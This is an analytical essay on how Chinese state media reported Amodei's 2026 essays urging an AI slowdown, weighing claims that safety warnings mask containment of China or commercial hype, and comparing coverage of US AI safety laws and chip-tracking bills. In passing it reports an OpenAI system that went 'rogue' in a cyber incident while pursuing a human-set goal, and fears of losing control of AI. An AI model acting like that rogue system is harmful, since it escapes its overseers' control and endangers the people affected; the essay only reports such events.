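The two articles are better evidence of how much it matters to China Daily who issues a warning and what they propose than of any change in its view of AI's dangers. The pause that a non-profit requested in 2023 would not have put Chinese labs at a disadvantage, whereas Amodei, a competitor, wanted to deprive them of chips.

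Amodei wanted the United States and other countries to try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of AI development. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) on 18 September, Liang Huaixin, a national security researcher at a Beijing university, said these demands were "framed as about AI safety" but exposed a desire to preserve America's advantage. If China took part and everyone slowed down by the same amount, whoever was ahead at the start would stay ahead. Li Yuhua's essay on Huxiu had described this as a trap for China.

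### Which ministry answered Amodei

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay, but its commerce ministry did not. Stan reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological hegemony, a remark she took from a Global Times report of 14 September. According to that report, the ministry made the statement a few days before the essay appeared, in response to American accusations of distillation. The confusion is understandable, because Amodei also demanded action against distillation and Global Times covered his essay and the ministry's statement together.

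The commerce ministry was replying to an accusation that Washington had made, so Stan is wrong to say that it treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said at a press conference on Monday 14 September that everyone should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern it. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) described this as a reply to Amodei's support for chip restrictions, days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

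Global Times gave two accounts of what Guo had been asked. On 16 September Qi wrote that Guo was responding to the "slow down" narrative. Two days later the newspaper's investigation reported that he had been asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. The later account is more specific and fits Guo's words better. If it is right, he used "fear-mongering" to reject the claim that China is dangerous, not to describe warnings about AI itself. In the remarks these outlets quoted, he took no position on whether AI should slow down.

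### How accurately Global Times quoted the essay

Global Times mostly quoted Amodei accurately but left out some of his reasons. Its 18 September investigation reproduced word for word his statement that labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but omitted his next sentence, in which he said progress would still seem fast.

The 14 September report opened more selectively, quoting Amodei as saying that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". In the passage that Bauschard reproduces, Amodei wrote that he agreed with Secretary Bessent on this point and gave two reasons. Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies were preventing. Even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

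Without the first of these reasons, a claim partly about safety looks like one about power alone. The newspaper also weakened its own case by dropping Bessent's name, since an executive who openly sides with the Treasury Secretary is useful evidence that safety warnings are meant to hold China back.

The report included the part of the essay that suits China, where Amodei said global pacing would require cooperation with China, a country with "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". As printed, the quotation seems to rank China first in the world. Amodei can hardly have meant that in an essay about protecting an American lead, and he was presumably comparing China with other authoritarian countries.

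### Whether the warning is a pretext

The argument in these articles runs as follows:

1. Amodei wants a wider American lead over China.
2. The measures he proposes would restrict China.
3. Therefore his concern about safety is a pretext.

The first statement is true. Global Times quoted Amodei's prediction that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. His argument for pacing has a milder version of the same aim, since he promised that labs could do their safety work without giving up America's lead.

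Under Amodei's rule, however, a lead also determines how far American labs can slow down. In an invented example, labs that were nine months ahead could slow down by nine months at most. If tighter chip controls added a year to their lead, they could slow down by 21 months, about as long as Amodei hoped to gain. Global Times itself reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent. With such a small lead, the slowdown Amodei wanted would hardly be possible unless China slowed down too.

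By the same figures, labs that used all 21 months for safety would have no lead left. Amodei cannot use the extra lead to slow down and also keep it for the years he called geopolitically the most important. The more of it he wants to keep, the better the containment reading fits his position.

The second statement is also true, and Amodei would not dispute it. But Global Times weakened the point by insisting that such measures do not work. It said in its July editorial that American restrictions had failed to stop China's progress, and in its September investigation that no barrier could stop Chinese open-source models. A failed attempt would still be an attempt to contain China, but it would be much less of a threat than the "Cold War playbook" article suggested.

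The conclusion doesn't follow from the two statements, because someone can want to stay ahead of China and also be right that AI is dangerous. The danger depends on what AI systems can do, not on why Amodei mentions it. The Hugging Face attack happened, and Chinese state outlets called it serious before his essay appeared.

The word "pretext" also implies that Amodei was hiding his real reason behind an acceptable one. But he stated his aim of slowing China in the published essay, where Global Times read it. He had no need to hide it in Washington, where the Speaker and the Treasury Secretary were already arguing for an American lead. If he had only wanted tighter chip controls, he could have asked for them on national security grounds, as Anthropic did in the Senate in December 2025, without also proposing to slow down American companies.

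His concern about safety also predates the essay. In 2023 he signed the extinction statement, which asked for nothing concerning China. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared legislators to the trees in *The Lord of the Rings* that take a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down their forest.

Some people who put safety first also see advantages in slowing China. The AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts the development of AI and has no chips or models to sell, published its own plan for a slowdown to reduce the risk to human existence. Its *How to pace the US frontier* counts a slower China among the benefits of slowing American companies, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

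These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the charge, that safety may be a real concern for Amodei and also a convenient way to present restrictions he wanted anyway. A foreign government that would refuse to help preserve American dominance might agree to help prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic was asking for tighter chip controls long before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack gave it a new argument for a policy it already supported. This version of the charge is close to what Liang Huaixin said, and to Hu Xijin's view that Amodei was after two birds with one arrow.

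The weakest part of Amodei's case is his assumption about the two countries' labs. He wrote that American companies were "carefully preventing" the risks of misaligned AI, but an American company's failure to prevent them had prompted his essay. Bauschard agrees that the United States must not simply stop while China continues, but he found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and he pointed out that drones also require factories, minerals and engineers.

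Bauschard then accused Amodei of assuming that Chinese AI would stay obedient while fearing that AI in general would not. That is a little unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. Amodei fears that everyone will be in danger if Chinese labs lose control of their systems, and he fears what the Chinese government will do with those systems if the labs keep control. Only the second fear depends on distrusting China in particular.

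### Whether shutting China out makes AI more dangerous

Global Times gave a better reply than the charge of bad faith when it argued that Amodei's remedy would increase the danger he fears. According to The Straits Times, Global Times warned that excluding China would make the world's AI development costlier, through more trial and error, and would raise the "risks of loss of control".

The short passages that Reuters quoted do not explain how exclusion would increase the risk, but it could plausibly do so in several ways. Researchers who cannot share results may repeat one another's mistakes. Chinese labs that are short of chips and afraid of falling behind may spend less time on testing. Above all, Beijing may refuse to join an agreement to slow down if it believes the Americans designed the agreement to keep China behind.

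That last possibility is a serious problem for Amodei because he agrees that pacing the whole world will require China. Xiang Ligang, the telecoms observer whom Global Times quoted, called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips. The two aren't strictly contradictory, since during the original Cold War Washington and Moscow signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons while the Western allies restricted the technology they sold to the Soviet Union.

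But the Soviet Union had caught up with the Americans in long-range missile launchers by the time it agreed to limit them. Amodei wants China to agree while it is behind, and has said he hopes to put it further behind. Beijing would have little reason to accept without something in return, and the obvious offer is the chips he wants to withhold.

Anthropic took the opposite view in its May paper, arguing that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if America had defended its advantage in computing power. The reasoning is that a government may welcome a limit if it expects to lose the race, but has no reason to accept one if it expects to win. But America, as the leader, would then have no reason to accept a limit unless it feared the technology itself.

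Events in September do not prove either view. The two governments were planning to discuss the safety of the most advanced AI that month, with export controls already in force, so restrictions had not made talks impossible. But talks are a long way from an agreement to limit training, which would require each side to check compliance inside the other's data centres.

Another danger does not depend on diplomacy. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A wider lead would then give American labs time to be careful, as Amodei hopes, but it could also persuade China that time was running out.

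### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It is unclear how Chinese state media reported it, but it bears on several of their claims. Most of the essay concerns what American law should require of American companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. These rules would apply to Anthropic and its American competitors, and none of them would reduce China's supply of chips.

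Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ma Jihua had predicted in Global Times that no company would actually slow down. Anthropic did, but the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The sequel also offers some support for the containment reading. Amodei again rejected a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added little about coordination between countries, the third step of his September plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, inferred that Amodei thought a slowdown within America could make the risks very small without an international agreement.

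Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, disagreed because he thought making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concluded that the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He wanted American labs to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China they were serious, and then to negotiate.

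Lifland's advice shares one point with the Chinese complaint, that no plan to control AI can work without China. But he also advised that if negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, America should develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down to gain more time.

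## The charge that safety warnings are hype

The hype reading explains the warnings by money and status. Unlike the containment reading, it does not depend on America trying to hold back China. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that people had accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit.

Global Times combined the two readings in its report of 14 September 2026. Of the three Chinese experts it interviewed, Xiang Ligang talked mostly about American hostility, while the other two talked mostly about business.

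### How fear could raise a company's value

Liu Shaoshan gave the clearest account of how hype would work. He directs research on embodied AI, the kind that controls robots, at an institute in Shenzhen. He told Global Times that in the short term technology companies have strong incentives to portray AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. His argument has three steps:

1. A company presents AI as a technology that will decide national competition, national security and even the future of civilisation.
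2. People stop seeing the company as an ordinary technology firm and begin to see it as "strategic infrastructure".
3. The company becomes more important to policymakers, rivals find it harder to enter the industry, and the company's valuation rises.

Liu did not explain how the second step leads to the third, but it is easy to see how it could. Governments tend to license and inspect infrastructure, and newcomers can less easily afford to comply. Investors may also expect a government to protect a company it cannot do without. Liu used to work with Amodei, but Global Times did not report anything he saw then that would reveal Amodei's motives. His account also applies to honest companies, because one that sincerely believed AI would decide the future of civilisation would say so too and gain just as much.

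Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a longer version of the argument three months earlier. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examined the June report in which Anthropic discussed a conditional pause. Anthropic had presented it as a sign of approaching danger that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software, and that an unreleased model had made some code run 52 times faster. The researchers pointed out that an investor could read the same figures as proof of technical leadership. They also quoted Sam Altman, who had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to exaggerating a risk before selling the solution. Altman was a competitor, and by September he was endorsing Amodei's call to slow down.

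In September 2025, China Daily had published a broader argument, *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), which Tsinghua University later posted on its website. Dong argued that governments and companies compete to define the greatest danger from AI because nobody can prove which it is. In Dong's view, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" directs attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes their owners both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong added that companies emphasise the risks they are best at handling, citing OpenAI's work on alignment and Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a method of training a model on written principles.

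Unusually for a state newspaper, China Daily let Dong apply this analysis to China as well. Dong called Beijing's slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" a narrative that challenges Western dominance. Dong also cautioned that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and said that technical research and practical safeguards are necessary however people define the risks.

Dong began with a question raised after Hinton's speech in Shanghai: if the threat is truly existential, why do countries go back to competing as soon as the conference ends? Dong answered that the warnings have themselves become a field of competition. But governments have also struggled to cooperate on climate change, a danger on which Dong says scientists solidly agree, so a lack of cooperation is weak evidence that a danger isn't real.

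Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Amodei had a different commercial motive. Xiao said he wanted to restrict Chinese access to American models and technology to protect Anthropic's advantage. Chinese companies release open models that compete with Anthropic's closed ones on cost and performance and are popular with developers worldwide.

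This argument is about money, but unlike Liu's, it depends on competition from China. It explains well why Amodei demands a crackdown on distillation, since a crackdown would make it harder for Chinese labs to build cheap rivals to Claude. But it doesn't explain why he wants to slow down American labs, since that would make it easier for those rivals to catch up with Anthropic.

### What Global Times took from Western critics

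Global Times supported its experts with quotations from the BBC, The Atlantic and the Associated Press (AP). Foreigners know the newspaper for its nationalism, so its charge against an American executive is more persuasive when Western journalists seem to share it. The Fudan researchers did the same on a larger scale, citing David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, the AI scientists Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, and Altman.

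The charge of hype is common in the West, so Global Times had real critics to cite. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products as so good that they are bad. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

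Global Times made some of its sources sound more certain than they were. In the passages it printed, the BBC reported that "some observers" thought Amodei's post was less about safety than about control of the technology, and The Atlantic predicted that "some people" would dismiss his essay as posturing. Both outlets were describing other people's opinions, but Global Times introduced the Atlantic passage with "The Atlantic raised similar questions", which presented the magazine as one of the critics. The newspaper printed nothing from either outlet in Amodei's defence.

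One critic, the American investor and podcast host Chamath Palihapitiya, did speak for himself. He wrote that Amodei was making the case "to stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Global Times took the remark from the BBC and quoted it accurately. The original post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026), consists of that remark and one sentence from Amodei's essay about the need to slow improvements in AI. Palihapitiya gave no reason to think a slowdown would stop open source.

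Global Times' changes to the AP's story matter more. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) carries the AP text, which reads "The stakes are high, even as some critics dismissed earlier warnings" as ways to generate excitement about AI. Global Times dropped the part about high stakes and changed "earlier warnings" to "such warnings", which applied the critics' old doubts to Amodei's new essay. It also printed the altered sentence without crediting the AP, although it credited the AP for the next one, on the planned stock-market listings.

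Global Times left out several facts in the ABC News text that fit poorly with the claim that the warnings are hype. The AP reported OpenAI's "unprecedented cyber incident" in July and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. It also quoted Joe Benton, who had left one of Anthropic's safety teams "to hold AI companies accountable" and thought humanity might not survive the transition to superintelligence. Global Times also left out a point that would have helped its case. Some researchers thought the word "rogue" made OpenAI's system sound too human, since it had been pursuing a goal that people set.

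Western critics of Amodei disagreed with one another. Later the same day, too late for Global Times to use, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson complained that he had not gone far enough. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) drew on Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

### What the stock-market listings show

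The timing of Anthropic's warnings is the best evidence for the charge that they are hype. According to Fudan University, the company raised 65 billion dollars in late May 2026 at a valuation of 965 billion. On 1 June it filed confidential papers for a stock market listing, and three days later it published its report on a pause. The Fudan researchers wrote that safety had long set Anthropic apart from its competitors and added to its valuation, so stressing it just before selling shares was commercially understandable.

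The September essay also came at a convenient time for Anthropic. According to *阿莫迪的响指* ("Amodei's finger snap", 2026), an article by the commercial commentary account Jinduan (锦缎) carried by the portal Phoenix, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by 17 billion dollars between April and May, by 13 billion the next month and by only 5 billion in July, when it reached about 65 billion. With its growth slowing, the company might well prefer investors to think about how powerful its next model will be.

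Jinduan accepted that the danger might be real. It said that when the leaders of a race all ask for a speed limit, either there is a cliff ahead or they want to make their lead permanent, and the cruellest possibility was that both were true. It found Amodei's reasons for fear convincing, but thought they did not explain why he published in September. They may explain the timing better than Jinduan allowed, because the attack on Hugging Face had happened only in July.

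Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in the largest public offering on record. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) put the company's value after the first day at 1.75 trillion dollars. Months of talk about catastrophe had clearly not frightened investors away. It is much harder to say whether the talk attracted them, since by Jinduan's figures annualised revenue had grown about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July. The valuation was also lower than the 2 trillion dollars that Wallstreetcn had mentioned in September, before Amodei's essay appeared.

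OpenAI's behaviour does not fit the charge of hype well. When Altman endorsed the slowdown, he added that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because a dispute over safety made it the wrong time. Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, reported that the company had pushed its listing into 2027. If fear of AI helped to sell AI shares, September would have been a good time to sell them, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

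The Fudan researchers also found it suspicious that Amodei had not signed the 2023 pause letter but proposed something similar once Anthropic was preparing to go public. They did not mention that he signed the extinction statement two months after the letter, when the company was far from going public.

Safety work can also make money without exaggerating the risks. Fortune (2026) reported in January that many of Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe had made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses want. It described another of Amodei's long essays as both a marketing message and an impassioned call to action. A company can profit from people's worry about a danger, but those profits aren't evidence of how likely the danger is.

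### Who gains from strict rules

Liu's argument that hype keeps rivals out has American supporters too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, quoted the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand's summary of Amodei's position, "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". It objected that only wealthy companies could afford the independent testing the proposal would require, and that limits on open models would hurt smaller firms.

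Amodei has replied that the effect of regulation depends on its contents. In August he wrote that Anthropic tried very hard to make proposals that would "disadvantage (slow down)" the companies at the frontier, according to Fortune (2026). It is fair to judge any particular rule by which companies it disadvantages. If only the developers of the most powerful models have to pay for testing, the cost falls on Anthropic and its largest rivals, whereas a rule that makes every developer pay is proportionally heavier for a start-up. Makers of open models face a further difficulty because they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

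Being treated as strategic can also hurt an AI company. Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June. Three days later, according to Fudan University, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, including its foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, then argued that the ability that worried the government was widely available in other companies' models.

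According to Liu, a company wants officials to believe that its product could decide the fate of nations. In this case, officials seem to have believed something similar, and Anthropic responded by insisting that its product was not so special. The Fudan researchers joked that Trump and his commerce secretary might have read the company's pause proposal closely. A company that describes its models as dangerous risks convincing a government that they are, though there is no evidence that the warnings caused the order.

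### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Many people who fear AI don't own an AI company. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the American blogger Scott Alexander used this fact to argue that the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false". He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

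Alexander also argued that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. This refutes the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell something. It is a weaker argument against the claim that they now exploit a danger they already believed in, by choosing when to talk about it and which rules to request, so "clearly false" is too strong.

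A defender of the hype reading could reply that academics also gain when people think their subject is important. Dong makes nearly this point, writing that every professional community raises its own value through the dangers it describes. But the same argument would apply to climate scientists and epidemiologists, and it gives no way to tell a true warning from a false one.

Hinton had left Google before he began to warn the public, and Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic when he did. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. People exaggerating for gain would presumably sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon is only one former employee, though his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him.

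### Whether hype and containment fit together

Liu Shaoshan complained about exaggeration in the short term, but he did not say that the danger was imaginary. Global Times reported his view that long-term risks should be taken seriously, though only at the end of one sentence and without saying which risks he meant. The charge of hype, as its best Chinese advocate makes it, is therefore compatible with a real danger of losing control of AI.

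Liu also combined the hype and containment readings, saying that the "China threat" narrative served America's geopolitical competition and made some AI companies seem more valuable. The exaggeration here is about China rather than AI. An investor who believes that a Chinese lead would be a disaster has a reason to pay more for Anthropic, whatever the chance that AI escapes human control.

The two readings conflict if the danger from AI itself is invented. The "Cold War playbook" article in Global Times warns that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely, which assumes that the danger is real. If it were invented, China would lose no safety by being left out of a plan to control AI. American labs would be slowing down for nothing while Chinese labs caught up, which Global Times should have welcomed.

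Exclusion would still hurt Chinese labs commercially. They would go without American chips, and if other countries adopted safety standards written without China, they might keep Chinese models out of foreign markets. These are good reasons to object to Amodei's plan even if AI is harmless. But they are reasons to oppose the safety rules altogether, and Global Times was also asking for China to help write them.

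Its pride in Chinese AI causes a similar difficulty. The Global Times report said AI was developing "at an unprecedented pace" and boasted that people had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. If American companies exaggerate what AI can do, the Chinese companies close behind them have less to boast about. The Chinese companies have the same incentive to exaggerate.

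## How American AI safety laws were reported

Global Times suspected American AI companies of asking for safety rules that would suit them. But legislators have also written their own rules since 2023, and the largest companies opposed one of the best-known bills. Coverage of these laws helps show whether Chinese state media objected to American safety rules in general or only to measures aimed at China.

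News reports can easily confuse rules for American AI developers with restrictions on China. Rules for developers, such as a duty to test new models, apply to companies like OpenAI and may slow them down. Restrictions on China, such as export controls, limit what Chinese companies can buy or use. Amodei's September proposals included both. The two are easier to confuse in Chinese because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a headline about American legislation on AI *anquan* could refer to dangerous models or to smuggled chips.

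### What the rules on American developers required

- President Biden's executive order, October 2023: companies training the most powerful models had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order also called for rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, so part of it affected Chinese companies. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.
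- California's SB 1047, 2024: developers of models costing more than 100 million dollars would have had to test them for the risk of catastrophic harm, be able to shut them down completely, and accept liability for severe damage. After advice from industry, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped a planned Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The bill then passed the State Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the state Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.
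- California's SB 53, September 2025: large developers must publish how they test their models for dangerous abilities and report severe incidents, and whistleblowers get stronger protection, as the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* explains. Newsom signed this one, also by Wiener. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), promised to help innovation as well as protect the public.
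- New York's RAISE Act, 2025: this law resembles SB 53 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. It was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's approval when Newsom signed SB 53, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*. Hochul signed a revised version that December.
- The federal push to override state laws: in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The following June a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a three-year override, and a safety group complained that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

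The warnings of September 2026 led to several more proposals in Congress, the most drastic from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

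Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill, which covered national security, civil liberties and protections for workers. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a narrower bill requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems.

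Three other senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their most capable models to prevent catastrophes. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could appeal to a federal court.

In mid-September, senators in both parties expected none of the proposed AI safety laws to pass soon. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described Trump's opposition to regulation as another obstacle.

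### How state media covered these rules

On 30 September 2024, Xinhua and CGTN reported the veto of SB 1047 as a dispute between people worried about safety and an industry worried about innovation. Xinhua's *California governor vetoes controversial AI bill* (2024) gave the two sides about equal space. Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations", and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm called it a gamble with public safety. Teri Olle, who runs a Californian advocacy group, blamed the power of "the deep-pocketed tech industry". On the other side, Xinhua cited Newsom, the California Chamber of Commerce and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

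CGTN's *California governor vetoes AI safety bill amid industry pushback* (2024) put the industry's opposition in the headline. CGTN included Wiener's complaint that companies' voluntary safety promises were often unenforceable, and named Elon Musk among those who favoured regulation. But it misstated Newsom's main objection. It reported that he thought the bill held all AI systems to one standard, though it had just explained that the bill covered only very expensive or computationally demanding models. Newsom had objected that the bill would put strict requirements on even the basic functions of a large system, however people used it.

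Both outlets reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI thought the bill could make America less competitive, but neither mentioned China or named any other competitor. Neither raised a charge of hypocrisy, although Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement sixteen months earlier and their companies were now opposing a law against catastrophic harm. That contrast would have helped a reporter argue that the warnings were hype.

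Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that supporters had turned to California while Congress was stalled, and that Anthropic and Musk had cautiously supported the bill. The Chinese reports did not mention the stalemate or Anthropic's position. They also left out Wiener's amendments, so the bill looked less accommodating to industry than it was.

CGTN credited "input from agencies", so some of the balance in its report may have come from other newsrooms. Both reports were in English, and China Daily's website also carried Xinhua's. Two Chinese-language web searches found no coverage of the bill by Xinhua or The Paper, so it is unclear what readers in China learned about it from state media.

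Coverage of the other laws is even harder to find. Four web searches, two of them in Chinese, found no report on SB 53 by Xinhua, China Daily, The Paper or Science and Technology Daily. Nearly all the results were in English, so Chinese-language reports may well exist. It is unclear how any of the six main outlets covered Biden's order, the RAISE Act or the attempts to override state laws.

Two news searches, one in Chinese, found no Chinese article about the September 2026 bills themselves. Liu Haoran's Global Times article on Jacob Coxon, which emphasised safety and political resistance, had touched on the debate in Congress. The newspaper's 16 September article on the two American camps emphasised rivalry with China.

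### Restrictions on China

In August 2025, the state-run English weekly Beijing Review distinguished unusually clearly between domestic rules and restrictions on China. In *AI: from technology myth to security alarm*, Lan Xinzhen (2025) wrote that countries were introducing their own frameworks for AI security, such as China's rules on generative AI, the European Union's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from an American government institute. Lan did not criticize the American guidelines.

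Lan then accused "technological nationalism" of "weaponizing AI security", citing American lawmakers who wanted kill switches and tracking devices in AI chips. The article argued that the world could not achieve the AI security it needs if a major power used AI security to contain others. It thus treated the chip proposals as containment, but not the American AI safety laws.

Lan was describing proposals such as the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the bill would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export. A chip might, for example, check in regularly with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that chips had been diverted.

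The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a version from July, lists several ways to comply. An exporter could arrange regular inspections at the customer's site, or an American company could certify that it still controlled the chips. A server at a known location could also "ping" the chip by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is farther away, since a poor connection can also cause a delay.

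The bill's supporters say openly that it is aimed at China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, the chairman of another House committee said America had to "defend our advantage over China" and stop the smuggling of its chips. By July, supporters expected to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. According to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), all three were priorities for lawmakers who wanted to "starve China of AI chips" and the equipment to make them.

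Lan was right that such bills are meant to contain China. Calling them a misuse of AI security is less accurate, because their sponsors mostly present them as a way to enforce export controls and keep an American lead. Some people who worry about AI itself also support them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which Xinhua had quoted criticizing the SB 1047 veto, defended chip tracking by pointing out that working prototypes already existed on one of Nvidia's chips. Lan did not mention this overlap, although it would have strengthened the accusation.

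China's internet regulator had taken up the issue before these articles appeared. On 31 July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip the company sold to China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for chip tracking. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The lawmakers' demands are weak evidence of a backdoor, since they would have had less reason to require tracking if the chips could already be tracked.

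### SB 1047 and the Chip Security Act compared

Xinhua and CGTN covered both SB 1047 and the chip bill, so each outlet's coverage of the two bills can be compared. The table sets their reports on the SB 1047 veto beside three articles from August 2025.

| Article | Kind | Purpose given for the bill | Arguments included | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, SB 1047 | News report | Reducing the risk of catastrophic harm | Both sides | Not mentioned |
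| CGTN, SB 1047 | News report | Preventing catastrophic harm | Both sides | Not mentioned |
| Xinhua, chip bill | Signed commentary | Surveillance and control in the name of security | Critics only | A target of American tracking, and a better example to follow |
| CGTN, chip bill | Unsigned feature | Keeping chip technology from China | Critics only, mostly unnamed | The target |
| CGTN, chip bill | Signed commentary | Preventing chips from being diverted to rivals | Mainly critics, with some sympathy for the aim | A competitor that deserves fair rules |

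The Xinhua commentary *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (Zeng, 2025) was the harshest. Zeng compared the chip bill to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines deceive people into thinking they are free, and wrote that Washington had "the instincts of a surveillance empire". The only person Zeng quoted on the bill was Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, who called mandatory kill switches "an open invitation for disaster". Zeng accused Washington of "Cold War paranoia" but described China as open to cooperation. Zeng did not give the American lawmakers' reasons for the bill, saying only that they disguised control as security.

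Xinhua's "surveillance empire" article contrasts with its report on SB 1047 partly because the first is a signed commentary and the second is a news report. Foreign readers could easily miss this difference. Reuters' *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking* (2025) identified the article as a Xinhua commentary, but its headline attributed the insult to "China".

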